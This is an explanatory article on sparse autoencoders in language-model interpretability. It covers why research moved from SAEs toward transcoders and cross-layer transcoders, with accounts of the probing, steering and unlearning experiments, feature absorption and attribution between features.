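# Refining a Struggling Interpretability Method: From Sparse Autoencoders to Transcoders and Attribution Graphs

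## Sparse autoencoders and the choice their users faced in 2025

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can name. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out the steps by which a neural network arrives at its output. Developers design the training process, but that process sets the network's internal numbers, so a company can release a model without knowing how it works. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) described SAEs and their close relatives as the most popular way to break a network into parts without labelled examples. Two months later, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it was setting aside fundamental research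 on SAEs for the time being. The next day Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a method that kept the main assumption behind SAEs but changed much of the rest.

### Inside a transformer

Today's language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token position to another, and an MLP part (for multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write a layer as two additions, which in simpler notation are:

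$$m_t = x_t + \sum_{h} \mathrm{head}_h(x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

$$y_t = m_t + \mathrm{MLP}(m_t)$$

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the vector at token position *t* when it enters the layer, *m<sub>t</sub>* is that vector after attention has added to it, and *y<sub>t</sub>* is the vector that leaves the layer. The sum runs over the attention heads *h*, the parallel units that make up the attention part. A head can use the vectors at the current position and the ones before it. Each layer reads the vector, and both of its parts add to the vector without overwriting it. At any depth, the vector is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

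The MLP part consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds its own fixed vector to the output in proportion to the result, which is the neuron's activation. Finding out what each neuron responds to mostly fails as a way to explain language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and knowing that it is active reveals little about what the model is processing.

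### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron serves several concepts. A space of 512 dimensions holds only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. If a model represents each concept as a direction, it can therefore fit in far more than 512 concepts, with some interference whenever several are present together. The interference stays small as long as most concepts are absent most of the time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) states that superposition requires this sparsity, because otherwise the interference cancels the benefit of representing more concepts. The paper then infers that one might recover the concepts by looking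 for a set of directions from which every activation vector can be rebuilt using only a few at a time.

Superposition is still a hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether it is actually true or only a useful way to think. Bricken and colleagues take no position on a related question, whether models are really composed of such directions or whether the directions are a convenient description after the fact.

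Another approach is to train models that have no superposition in the first place. Anthropic's team spent a good deal of time on this and gave it up, for a reason that a small example shows. Suppose a network has a single neuron that either fires or stays silent, and there are four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but cannot distinguish the other three situations, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always narrows the next token to two possibilities, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. The mixed neuron gives a lower loss, although the example involves no superposition. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the standard training objective of language models favours mixed neurons even when sparsity makes superposition impossible.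 That left the option of training the model as usual and decomposing its activations afterwards.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE does this with two layers. The first, the encoder, turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The second, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector from the few that are not. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the version that Anthropic applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized commercial model. In lighter notation than theirs it reads:

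$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + a_i)$$

$$\hat{x} = c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_F d_F$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|x-\hat{x}|^2 + \lambda\,\big(f_1 |d_1| + f_2 |d_2| + \dots + f_F |d_F|\big)\right]$$

The symbols are as follows:

- *x* is the activation vector, with *D* entries, after a rescaling that gives it a standard average size, and *x̂* is the SAE's reconstruction of it.
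- *F* is the number of features, far larger than *D*, and *f<sub>i</sub>* is the activation of feature *i* on this input.
- *e<sub>i</sub>* and *d<sub>i</sub>* are the encoder vector and the decoder vector of feature *i*. The encoder vector determines when the feature becomes active; the decoder vector is the direction that the feature contributes, and |*d<sub>i</sub>*| is its length.
- *a<sub>i</sub>* (a number) and *c* (a vector) are constants fixed in training, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero.
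- 𝓛 is the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, and 𝔼 is the average over the training data.
- λ sets the price of activity.

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to the strength of each active feature. The two terms conflict because a more accurate reconstruction needs more active features, which increases the penalty. The penalty also multiplies each feature's activation by the length of its decoder vector. Without that factor, training could halve a feature's activation and double its decoder vector, which would halve that feature's penalty without changing the reconstruction.

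A feature is one unit of the trained dictionary, and researchers hope that each feature represents one concept a person would recognise. Some prefer the word "latent", because "feature" also refers to any concepts the model itself may contain.

An SAE's encoder has to recover a long vector from a short one, a problem that in general has no unique answer. Recovery is possible only because the long vector is almost all zeros, and even then an exact solution is computationally intractable in general. Stronger algorithms than the SAE exist for the approximate problem. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE partly because it scales to very large datasets and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might find structure the model itself cannot use. An SAE has about the same form as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at separating features.

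They first trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and studied a dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, and many responded to the same idea in several languages. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens.

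Nobody has a list of the true concepts to judge such a dictionary against. Bricken and colleagues wanted a person to be able to say when a feature is active and what changing it does later in the model, and they wanted the two accounts to agree. They also wanted the features together to explain a good part of what the layer does. The loss measures none of this directly. Templeton and colleagues found it a useful proxy but had little confidence that it was the best one.

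The core assumption behind sparse autoencoders is that a model's activity can be explained by a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can keep this assumption while changing which activity the features should account for, how many layers they cover, the kind of encoder or penalty, or the training text.

### From October 2023 to March 2025

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* appeared in September 2023, and *Towards Monosemanticity* followed on 4 October. These two founding papers came from groups working independently, and both built on an earlier Anthropic study of superposition in toy models.

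By January 2024 Anthropic's researchers were already trying an alternative to SAEs. In that month's issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes, four of the researchers described training a sparse network to use activations at one point in the model to predict those at a later point, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. One version, now called a transcoder, read the residual stream just before an MLP layer and predicted the layer's output. The team could not yet tell whether the resulting features were better or worse than those of an SAE, but the design made it much easier to analyse circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together produce some behaviour. The March issue of *Circuits Updates* (2024) carried a further note on using features to find circuits.

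Later in 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda carried out the first full study of transcoders, on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They credited the idea to earlier proposals by Templeton and others. Nanda works at Google DeepMind and also signed its March 2025 announcement, so the redesign was not the work of one company alone.

Google DeepMind was meanwhile working on SAEs themselves, and in an earlier progress update its team gave its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing further basic science on them. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues redesigned the SAE to counter side effects of the sparsity penalty and reported a better trade-off than with the prevailing training methods.

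Anthropic's researchers also thought the plain SAE was far from finished. In the July issue of *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah pointed out that a dictionary of 13 million features had entries for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. He thought at least a hundred times as many features were still missing, and suspected that the rarest might never be found.

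Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders, dictionaries whose features can read from and write to several layers at once, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a note published on 25 October 2024. They also reported preliminary experiments with "cross-layer transcoders" and listed two ideas they were exploring for circuit work: holding the attention pattern fixed for a given prompt, and assembling sparse parts into a "replacement model".

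By early 2025, researchers had published doubts about SAEs. The January survey by Sharkey and colleagues, who included staff of both Anthropic and DeepMind, devoted several pages to the method's practical and conceptual limitations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported that simpler tools could match the apparent successes of SAEs in several uses. On 26 March, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) announced that DeepMind would give SAE research lower priority, after an experiment in which SAEs did worse than linear probes (simple classifiers trained on labelled activations) at detecting harmful requests. The next day, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presented Anthropic's finished method, alongside a companion paper that applied it to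 Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Anthropic's redesign was under way before DeepMind's results appeared, so it was not a response to them, even though the two publications came a day apart. Anthropic had described its first transcoder experiments fourteen months before DeepMind's post, and the cross-layer version, the fixed attention and the replacement model five months before it. The stated aim was different too. Ameisen and colleagues wanted to trace how features act on one another to produce an output, and they preferred transcoders to SAEs because transcoders let them study those direct interactions. Anthropic's researchers did know in 2024 that SAEs missed a great deal, which may well have shaped the work.

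"Refine or leave" is therefore partly a later framing, but it reflects a real disagreement. Smith and colleagues explicitly extended their pessimism to transcoders and crosscoders, which they thought unlikely to be a "gamechanger any time soon". Anyone planning a team's next year of work in the spring of 2025 could read both publications and faced a real choice between them, regardless of which laboratory had reached its position first.

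### Refinement and reallocation

Refinement means changing parts of a method while keeping its core idea, and reallocation means moving people and computing power from it to other work.

Refinements of the SAE range from slight to drastic. A gated SAE changes how active features are selected but still reconstructs the same activations. A transcoder changes what the features have to predict. A cross-layer transcoder also lets each feature write to multiple layers, which makes it look rather unlike the SAE of 2023. All three still explain activity with a large dictionary of features, few of which are active at any moment. A linear probe detects one labelled concept and has no dictionary, so a team that switches to probes is using a different method, even if the mathematics is similar.

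DeepMind only partly moved away from SAEs. Smith and colleagues stopped prioritizing *fundamental* SAE research "for the moment", but kept SAEs in their toolkit, mainly for exploring failures that nobody understands yet. They said they could imagine returning to fundamental research if a particularly important and tractable direction turned up, or if someone made significant progress on the core problems. They wanted other researchers to spend less effort on small gains in the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on finding out why a known fault occurs and whether a given change removes it. They cited Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example, because a fairly modest change to the loss seemed to have made real headway against two such faults.

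So a laboratory can cut the staff on a method while still backing one repair to it. Refining a method can also take resources from other work, since the rebuilt version may need more than the old one. Ameisen and colleagues warn that training a cross-layer transcoder takes significant up-front resources and effort. They judged the clearer circuits worth it, but added that per-layer transcoders, which need fewer resources, or even plain neurons can still yield useful insights with the rest of their procedure unchanged.

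## Finding out which part of the method failed

Anyone who wants to refine a method has to work out why it failed before choosing what to change. Suppose a classifier built on SAE features misses harmful requests that a simpler classifier catches. The cause may be the implementation, such as the training text, the dictionary size or the loss, and retraining can fix that. It may be the design, meaning which activity the features reconstruct and at what point in the model, and changing those choices can fix it. The core idea may also be wrong, so that no small set of features could ever add up to the concept, which is a reason to drop the method. Or the test may be the wrong one because even a perfect dictionary would not win it, which is only a reason to change the test.

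### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues chose a task on which they expected SAEs to have an advantage. A linear probe can use every number in an activation vector, so it can easily learn accidental regularities in its training examples. A probe restricted to a few features, each standing for a concept, should be less likely to do this and should remain more accurate when the inputs change. They tested this idea by using probes to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. Their SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models.

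The training data combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless instructions from another. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to make a model answer something it would normally refuse. These requests were labelled "harmful" whether or not the jailbreak worked. Other examples placed harmful-looking text inside innocent tasks, such as counting its words. The out-of-distribution test, which measures how well a probe works on unfamiliar kinds of input, used different datasets, jailbreaks and innocent tasks. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

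The score was AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on out-of-distribution data. Probes on a single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on the validation data, but they did worse than the linear probe on out-of-distribution data. The team had predicted the opposite.

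It is less clear how far the SAE probes fell behind the linear probe. The post's summary calls the result "distinctly worse", while its detailed account describes a small gap that generally remains once a probe has five or more features. The linear probe was also nearly perfect, which left the experiment little room to show an advantage for SAEs.

Part of the shortfall came from the training text. DeepMind had trained the original chat SAEs on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on conversations with the model. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data worked about as well, and adding the prompts from the probing task to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

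Smith and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation vector instead of the original. This probe can use every feature, so a drop in performance cannot come from the limit on the number of features. The drop was about 0.002 on in-distribution data and 0.048 on out-of-distribution data. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat reduced the latter only to 0.039. The SAE's reconstruction had lost information relevant to harmful intent, which hurt performance mainly on out-of-distribution data.

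The team offered several explanations for the remaining failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even an ideal dictionary would not isolate it. That could be a fundamental problem for SAEs, or the people who labelled the data may just have used a vague concept, although the linear probe's success would then be surprising. Alternatively, the SAE may have learned the right concepts imperfectly or missed some of them, in which case better training might help. Accidental regularities may also have features as clear as those for the real signal, so a short list of features would not protect against them. Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these explanations were true.

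While inspecting SAE features, the researchers noticed that one of the best at separating the two training sets responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They cleaned the data to remove such accidental regularities before running the final comparison. This also helped the linear probe, so the published scores somewhat understate what the SAE contributed.

### Probing on 113 datasets

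A single task may suit SAEs badly. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, ranging from whether a headline made the front page to whether one sentence logically follows from another. The study is not fully independent of DeepMind's, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both, but it covers far more tasks. Most of it also uses Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope, and the researchers repeated the core experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

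They compared SAE probes with five other methods: logistic regression (a standard linear probe), logistic regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. To measure what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes as an extra option, they first chose the best of the five ordinary methods for each dataset on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the list and chose again. This guards against the common mistake of training many SAE probes and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test data.

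With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers had expected little from SAEs here, so they tested harder conditions, cutting the training examples to as few as two or making one class much rarer than the other. Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain in either case. When the researchers flipped up to half of the labels at random, SAE probes showed no advantage in a direct comparison with logistic regression. On eight datasets with altered test inputs, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression.

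One of those eight involved detecting the phrase "living room". A single feature did this in English with a score of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase. The probe used the feature whose description best fitted the task, and that feature was narrower than its description. Removing irrelevant-looking features from the probe raised the out-of-distribution score by only 0.024 on this task and 0.052 on another, far less than the total fall, so spurious correlations explained little of the problem.

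Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each feature's highest activation over the whole prompt, not just its value on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes in that comparison still used only the last token. After the researchers added an ordinary probe that could also combine information across tokens, the share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had depended on the weaker baseline.

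SAEs were still somewhat useful for inspecting data. One feature responded to ungrammatical sentences and led the team to many wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset. On those sentences, the feature was more accurate than logistic regression. But logistic regression, though trained on the same faulty labels, had also flagged truly ungrammatical sentences, so the SAE was a convenient way to find the errors but not the only one.

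Kantamneni and colleagues say that their results cannot rule out uses of SAEs on other tasks. They also concede that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might help a probe only a little. Smith and colleagues had the same doubt, and said their work left them more confused about whether an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. One commenter on their post argued that the comparison favored probes from the start, because a linear probe is close to the ideal tool when given clean labels for a human concept, while an SAE may have correctly found a slightly different concept that the model really uses. On that view, the probing results partly reflect a flaw in the test. They are still evidence against using SAEs to detect concepts for which people already have labels.

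### Steering and unlearning

Steering means altering a model's activations while it writes, to push its text toward a chosen concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods with prompting on two Gemma 2 models. Another language model graded each text on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and these grades were combined into a score from 0 to 2. Steering with SAE features averaged 0.165, while asking for the concept in the prompt averaged 0.894.

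The feature labels were partly responsible. A language model had written them automatically, and Wu and colleagues thought they leaned toward individual words and missed more abstract ideas. When the researchers chose features using labelled examples instead of the automatic labels, the SAE's score for detecting concepts rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the best method's 0.942. So the dictionary often did contain a feature good enough for detection, but the automatic labels had led the researchers to the wrong one. Steering did not improve, so a feature can detect a concept well without being useful for making the model produce it.

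A year later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better steering from existing Gemma Scope SAEs. They matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, filtered out matches that were unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best pairs. For several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, had in *AxBench*. Prompting still worked better. The comparison somewhat favours the SAEs, because the tags were simpler than the concepts in the original benchmark (prompting also scored higher on them) and the researchers picked features that matched well. But they did not change the SAEs themselves, so much of the original failure must have come from how people labelled and chose the features.

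Unlearning aims to remove specific knowledge from a model without harming its other abilities. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this with sparse autoencoder features on two small Gemma models, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They counted only questions that a model got right under all 24 orderings of the answers, which for one model left 172 of 1,273. Setting a relevant feature to zero had no noticeable effect. They had to force features to negative values, and on the newer model they needed 10 to 20 features to remove a large share of the knowledge. This hurt performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than an existing fine-tuning method did at a similar level of unlearning, although it seemed to harm the prediction of ordinary web text less.

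Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the features' directions mattered by keeping the original features as triggers but pushing the activations in random directions. Unlearning became much less effective on the newer model but worked just as well on the older one. In the older model, then, the features may have served mainly to detect biology questions, while almost any large disturbance spoiled the answers. The researchers concluded that success would require a large change to either the SAE's training or the way of intervening, but they could not tell from their experiment which one.

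### Faults in the features themselves

Task scores reveal that something is wrong without revealing what. Researchers have found more specific faults by looking at individual features.

Feature splitting occurs when a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. For example, a "math" feature may be replaced by separate features for algebra and geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports an SAE with one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Splitting is often harmless, because a person can recognise the related features and group them. But the number of features and how specific they are depend on the size of the dictionary, so counting features is a poor way to estimate how many concepts the model has.

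Feature absorption is harder to notice. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", even though the model could spell the word. A different feature, specific to "short", was active instead. Its direction contained a small component of "starts with S", and its activation was about five times as strong as the general feature's typically was, which compensated for the component's small size. When the researchers removed that component, the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

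The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Let *p* be the direction for "starts with S" and *c* the direction for the rest of the meaning of "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation vector for "short" is *p* + *c*. An SAE can rebuild it exactly in two ways, which cost different amounts under the loss from the previous section:

$$\text{two separate features:}\quad 1\cdot p + 1\cdot c, \qquad \text{penalty} = \lambda(1+1) = 2\lambda$$

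$$\text{one absorbing feature:}\quad 1\cdot (p + c), \qquad \text{penalty} = \lambda\,|p+c| = \sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\,\lambda$$

The two solutions have the same loss on every other S-word. Absorption therefore lowers the loss each time "short" appears, without making reconstruction worse. A penalty on the number of active features has the same effect, since one feature replaces two.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with artificial data in which they knew the true concepts. When four concepts occurred independently, a small SAE recovered all of them. When one concept occurred only together with another, the SAE's feature for the broader concept did not activate whenever the narrower one was present. The team also found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs it examined, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not get rid of it. This matters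 for safety because a feature that seems to track deception could fail to activate on some cases of deception, and a person looking at its strongest examples would not notice the failures.

SAEs also leave part of the activity unreconstructed. The drop of 0.048 in DeepMind's experiment is an example of the harm this can do. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a later statement by the same team, calls this error significant and reports no sign of it going away. Larger SAEs do capture concepts that smaller ones left in the error, so it is not just noise from superposition. Nobody has shown that recovering all of it by adding features is practical.

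Even a perfect SAE would have another limitation. It is designed to reconstruct a vector at one point in the model, and its loss does not measure how the model computed that vector. More data or a larger dictionary would not change this. In Google DeepMind's words, SAEs "are about representations not mechanisms". Suppose that one SAE finds a "starts with S" feature active at layer 3 and another finds a feature for the answer "S" active at layer 10. The two dictionaries do not show whether the earlier feature contributed to the later one, or which attention heads or MLP layers connect them. A researcher can switch off the earlier feature and measure what changes, as Chanin and colleagues did with single features, but this shows the effect on one input and not the steps that produced it.

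### Why better reconstruction was a poor guide

For much of 2024, researchers judged new kinds of SAE mainly by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations at equal sparsity, measured as the average number of active features. They measured accuracy by the reconstruction error, or by how much worse the model's predictions became when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. This comparison takes little compute and doesn't require a list of true concepts, which made it easy to optimise.

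To check whether the newer designs were also more useful, Kantamneni and colleagues ran their probing tasks on eight kinds of SAE published between October 2023 and December 2024. In standard conditions, the later ones did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant and was small compared with the spread of the scores. The eight included the Matryoshka SAE, whose altered loss had reduced absorption. So a change can reduce one known fault without clearly improving performance on a task, either because the fault was not the main obstacle or because the task was a poor test of it.

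Absorption also shows that scoring SAEs on sparsity and reconstruction can be misleading. An SAE whose "short" feature absorbs "starts with S" uses fewer active features for the same reconstruction, so it scores better than an SAE that keeps the two features separate. A team that improves this score may be making its features less reliable without knowing it.

The reverse can also happen. Smith and colleagues tried to remove features that respond to a large share of all tokens and that people often can't interpret. They added a penalty that rises steeply for very frequent features, and most of these features disappeared. Reconstruction at equal sparsity, the usual measure, became slightly worse, but interpretability scores tended to improve when the team gave more weight to the most frequently active features. The researchers were still unsure that they had improved the SAE, since the penalty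 might only have split frequent, unreadable features into rarer ones that were just as unreadable.

There is also no single right level of sparsity. Kantamneni and colleagues got better probes from SAEs with more active features. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter features tended to miss many cases in very sparse SAEs and to respond to too many in denser ones. Jørgensen and Hansen saw little effect of sparsity on steering.

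Google DeepMind's team later wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in its 2024 work, and thought it would have progressed much faster had it measured SAEs on practical tasks. Some of its new designs had lowered the reconstruction error, but the team did not know how low the error had to be or what an SAE with a given error could do. It felt that it had learned little in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could make any activation readable. It learned far more from predictions that could fail, such as the one about harmful requests.

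### Sorting the faults

None of these results directly refutes the core idea. To refute it, a researcher would need to know a model's true concepts and show that no sparse dictionary could recover its activity from them. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest studying small models trained on board games, where people know more about the true concepts. For large language models, the evidence is indirect, and most of it fits more than one explanation.

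Smith and colleagues warned that "it's extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues". Absorption, for example, looked fundamental because it persisted across sizes and sparsity levels, but the Matryoshka SAE then reduced it. However, if concepts often form hierarchies, the sparsest description of a model's activity may not be the one the model uses, which would be a problem for the core idea. The middle column of the table is therefore a judgement on present evidence, and the right-hand column lists changes that could work in principle.

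| Fault | What it counts against | Change that could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak features for concepts that matter in chat | Implementation: training text | Train or fine-tune on conversations; this closed about half the gap in DeepMind's test |
| Labels that point to the wrong feature | Implementation: labelling, not the dictionary | Choose and label features with the help of annotated examples |
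| A feature that works in one language or setting only | Implementation, or the core idea if the model has no shared concept to find | Train on more varied text |
| Feature splitting | Implementation: dictionary size | Choose a size to suit the purpose, or group related features |
| Feature absorption | Implementation: the loss; possibly the core idea | Use a loss that does not favour merging a general concept into a specific one |
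| Unreconstructed activity | Implementation, or the core idea if some activity is not sparse | Train larger or better dictionaries, and keep the error in view as a separate term |
| No account of how the model computed a feature | Design | Train features to account for what a layer does, not only for the vector at one point |
| A concept that no small set of features captures | The core idea, or the yardstick if the human concept is vague | None within the method; use a probe if labels exist |
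| Better reconstruction without better results in use | Yardstick | Judge SAEs on tasks with strong competing methods |

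## Choosing what to change: transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

The redesign makes two changes that a team can adopt separately. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs a vector from itself. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also lets each feature contribute to the outputs of later MLP layers. In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), features write only to their own layer. Ameisen and colleagues trained both kinds on the same model, so their results show what writing across layers adds.

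### How an MLP layer obscures the influence between SAE features

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on the vectors that enter an MLP layer and another on the vectors that leave it, and wants to know how strongly feature A, before the layer, influences feature B, after it. The layer's neurons lie between the two. In the simplest case there is one neuron, and B's activation equals the neuron's output. The neuron computes ReLU(*u* + *r*), where *u* is A's activation and *r* is the total input from all other features. Let *u* be 2 on three prompts that differ only in *r*:

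| Input from other features (*r*) | Output with A | Output without A | Effect of removing A | A's activation × slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature A is equally active on all three prompts, but it raises the neuron's output by 2 on the first, by 0.5 on the second and not at all on the third. The last column shows a common shortcut, which multiplies A's activation by the slope of the neuron's output. The slope is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is silent. On the second prompt, the shortcut gives 2, although removing A changes the output by only 0.5. With either measure, the result for one prompt does not carry over to the next.

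In a real layer there are many neurons, and Dunefsky and colleagues point out that an SAE feature is typically a mixture of a very large number of them. They write the shortcut for this general case as

$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

where *z* is the earlier feature's activation, *z′* is the later one's, and *y* is the output of the MLP layer. The last factor, the slope of the layer's output with respect to the earlier feature, depends on which neurons are active and so changes with the prompt.

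This limits what a researcher can conclude. In an example from the same paper, an experiment on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames helps activate a later feature. The experiment does not show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature is ever active without it. Averaging over many prompts gives a general figure but doesn't describe what happened on any particular prompt.

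### Predicting a layer's output from its input

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE and a different target. With the symbols used earlier for the SAE, Dunefsky and colleagues' version is:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + a_i)$$

$$\hat{y} = c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_F d_F$$

$$\mathcal{L} = |\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}|^2 + \lambda\,(f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_F)$$

Here *x* is the vector that enters the MLP layer, MLP(*x*) is what the layer adds to the residual stream, and *ŷ* is the transcoder's prediction of MLP(*x*). The transcoder is also an MLP layer, much wider than the original but with few units active at a time, and a researcher can replace the original with it.

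The influence of a feature *s* in one layer on a feature *t* in a later layer now follows in three steps:

1. Feature *t* becomes active when *e<sub>t</sub>* · *x* + *a<sub>t</sub>* is positive, where *x* is the residual stream just before the later MLP layer.
2. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the product *e<sub>t</sub>* · *x* splits into one term for each earlier part of the model, including a term *e<sub>t</sub>* · MLP(*x*) for the layer that contains *s*.
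3. If the transcoder is accurate, its prediction can stand in for MLP(*x*). The prediction is a sum over features, so this term splits again into one term per feature.

The term that belongs to *s* is

$$\text{contribution of } s \text{ to } t = f_s \times (d_s \cdot e_t)$$

Only the activation *f<sub>s</sub>* depends on the prompt. The product of the decoder vector of *s* and the encoder vector of *t* is fixed once training ends, so a researcher can calculate it without running the model on any text. If the activation is 2.0 and the product is 0.3, *s* contributes 0.6 to the sum that determines whether *t* is active. On a prompt where the activation is 0.5, *s* contributes 0.15.

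The computation still includes a ReLU, now inside each feature, so a contribution of 0.6 will not activate *t* if the other contributions are negative enough. Ordinary neurons also have fixed weights between them. The advantage here is that the weight connects two features a person may be able to understand, with no unreadable neurons in between.

The formula covers only the direct route through the residual stream at one token position. Attention heads can also carry influence from other positions. Dunefsky and colleagues included those routes by treating each head's attention pattern on the prompt as given, so they did not explain why a head attended where it did.

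They then picked random features from a transcoder on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, and tried to work out what each one responded to from the fixed weights, without reading any text that activated it. Multiplying a first-layer feature's encoder vector by the vector of every token in the vocabulary shows which tokens would activate the feature. For one such feature, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all parts of European surnames.

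In one of these blind studies, the researchers traced an unknown feature in a later layer back to earlier features for semicolons, years such as 1973, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that it responded to semicolons inside academic citations. When they looked at the text, the feature's strongest examples included the semicolon in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

Fixed weights can also mislead. Ameisen and colleagues later found that two features may have a large weight between them even if they are never active together, in which case the weight has no effect on the model's behavior. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest fixed weights led to features with no apparent connection to games. Ranking the connections by how often and how strongly both features were active together gave a more sensible list. However, this ranking depends heavily on the activity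 statistics and handles suppression poorly, since a feature that reliably suppresses another will rarely be active alongside it.

### Comparing transcoders with SAEs

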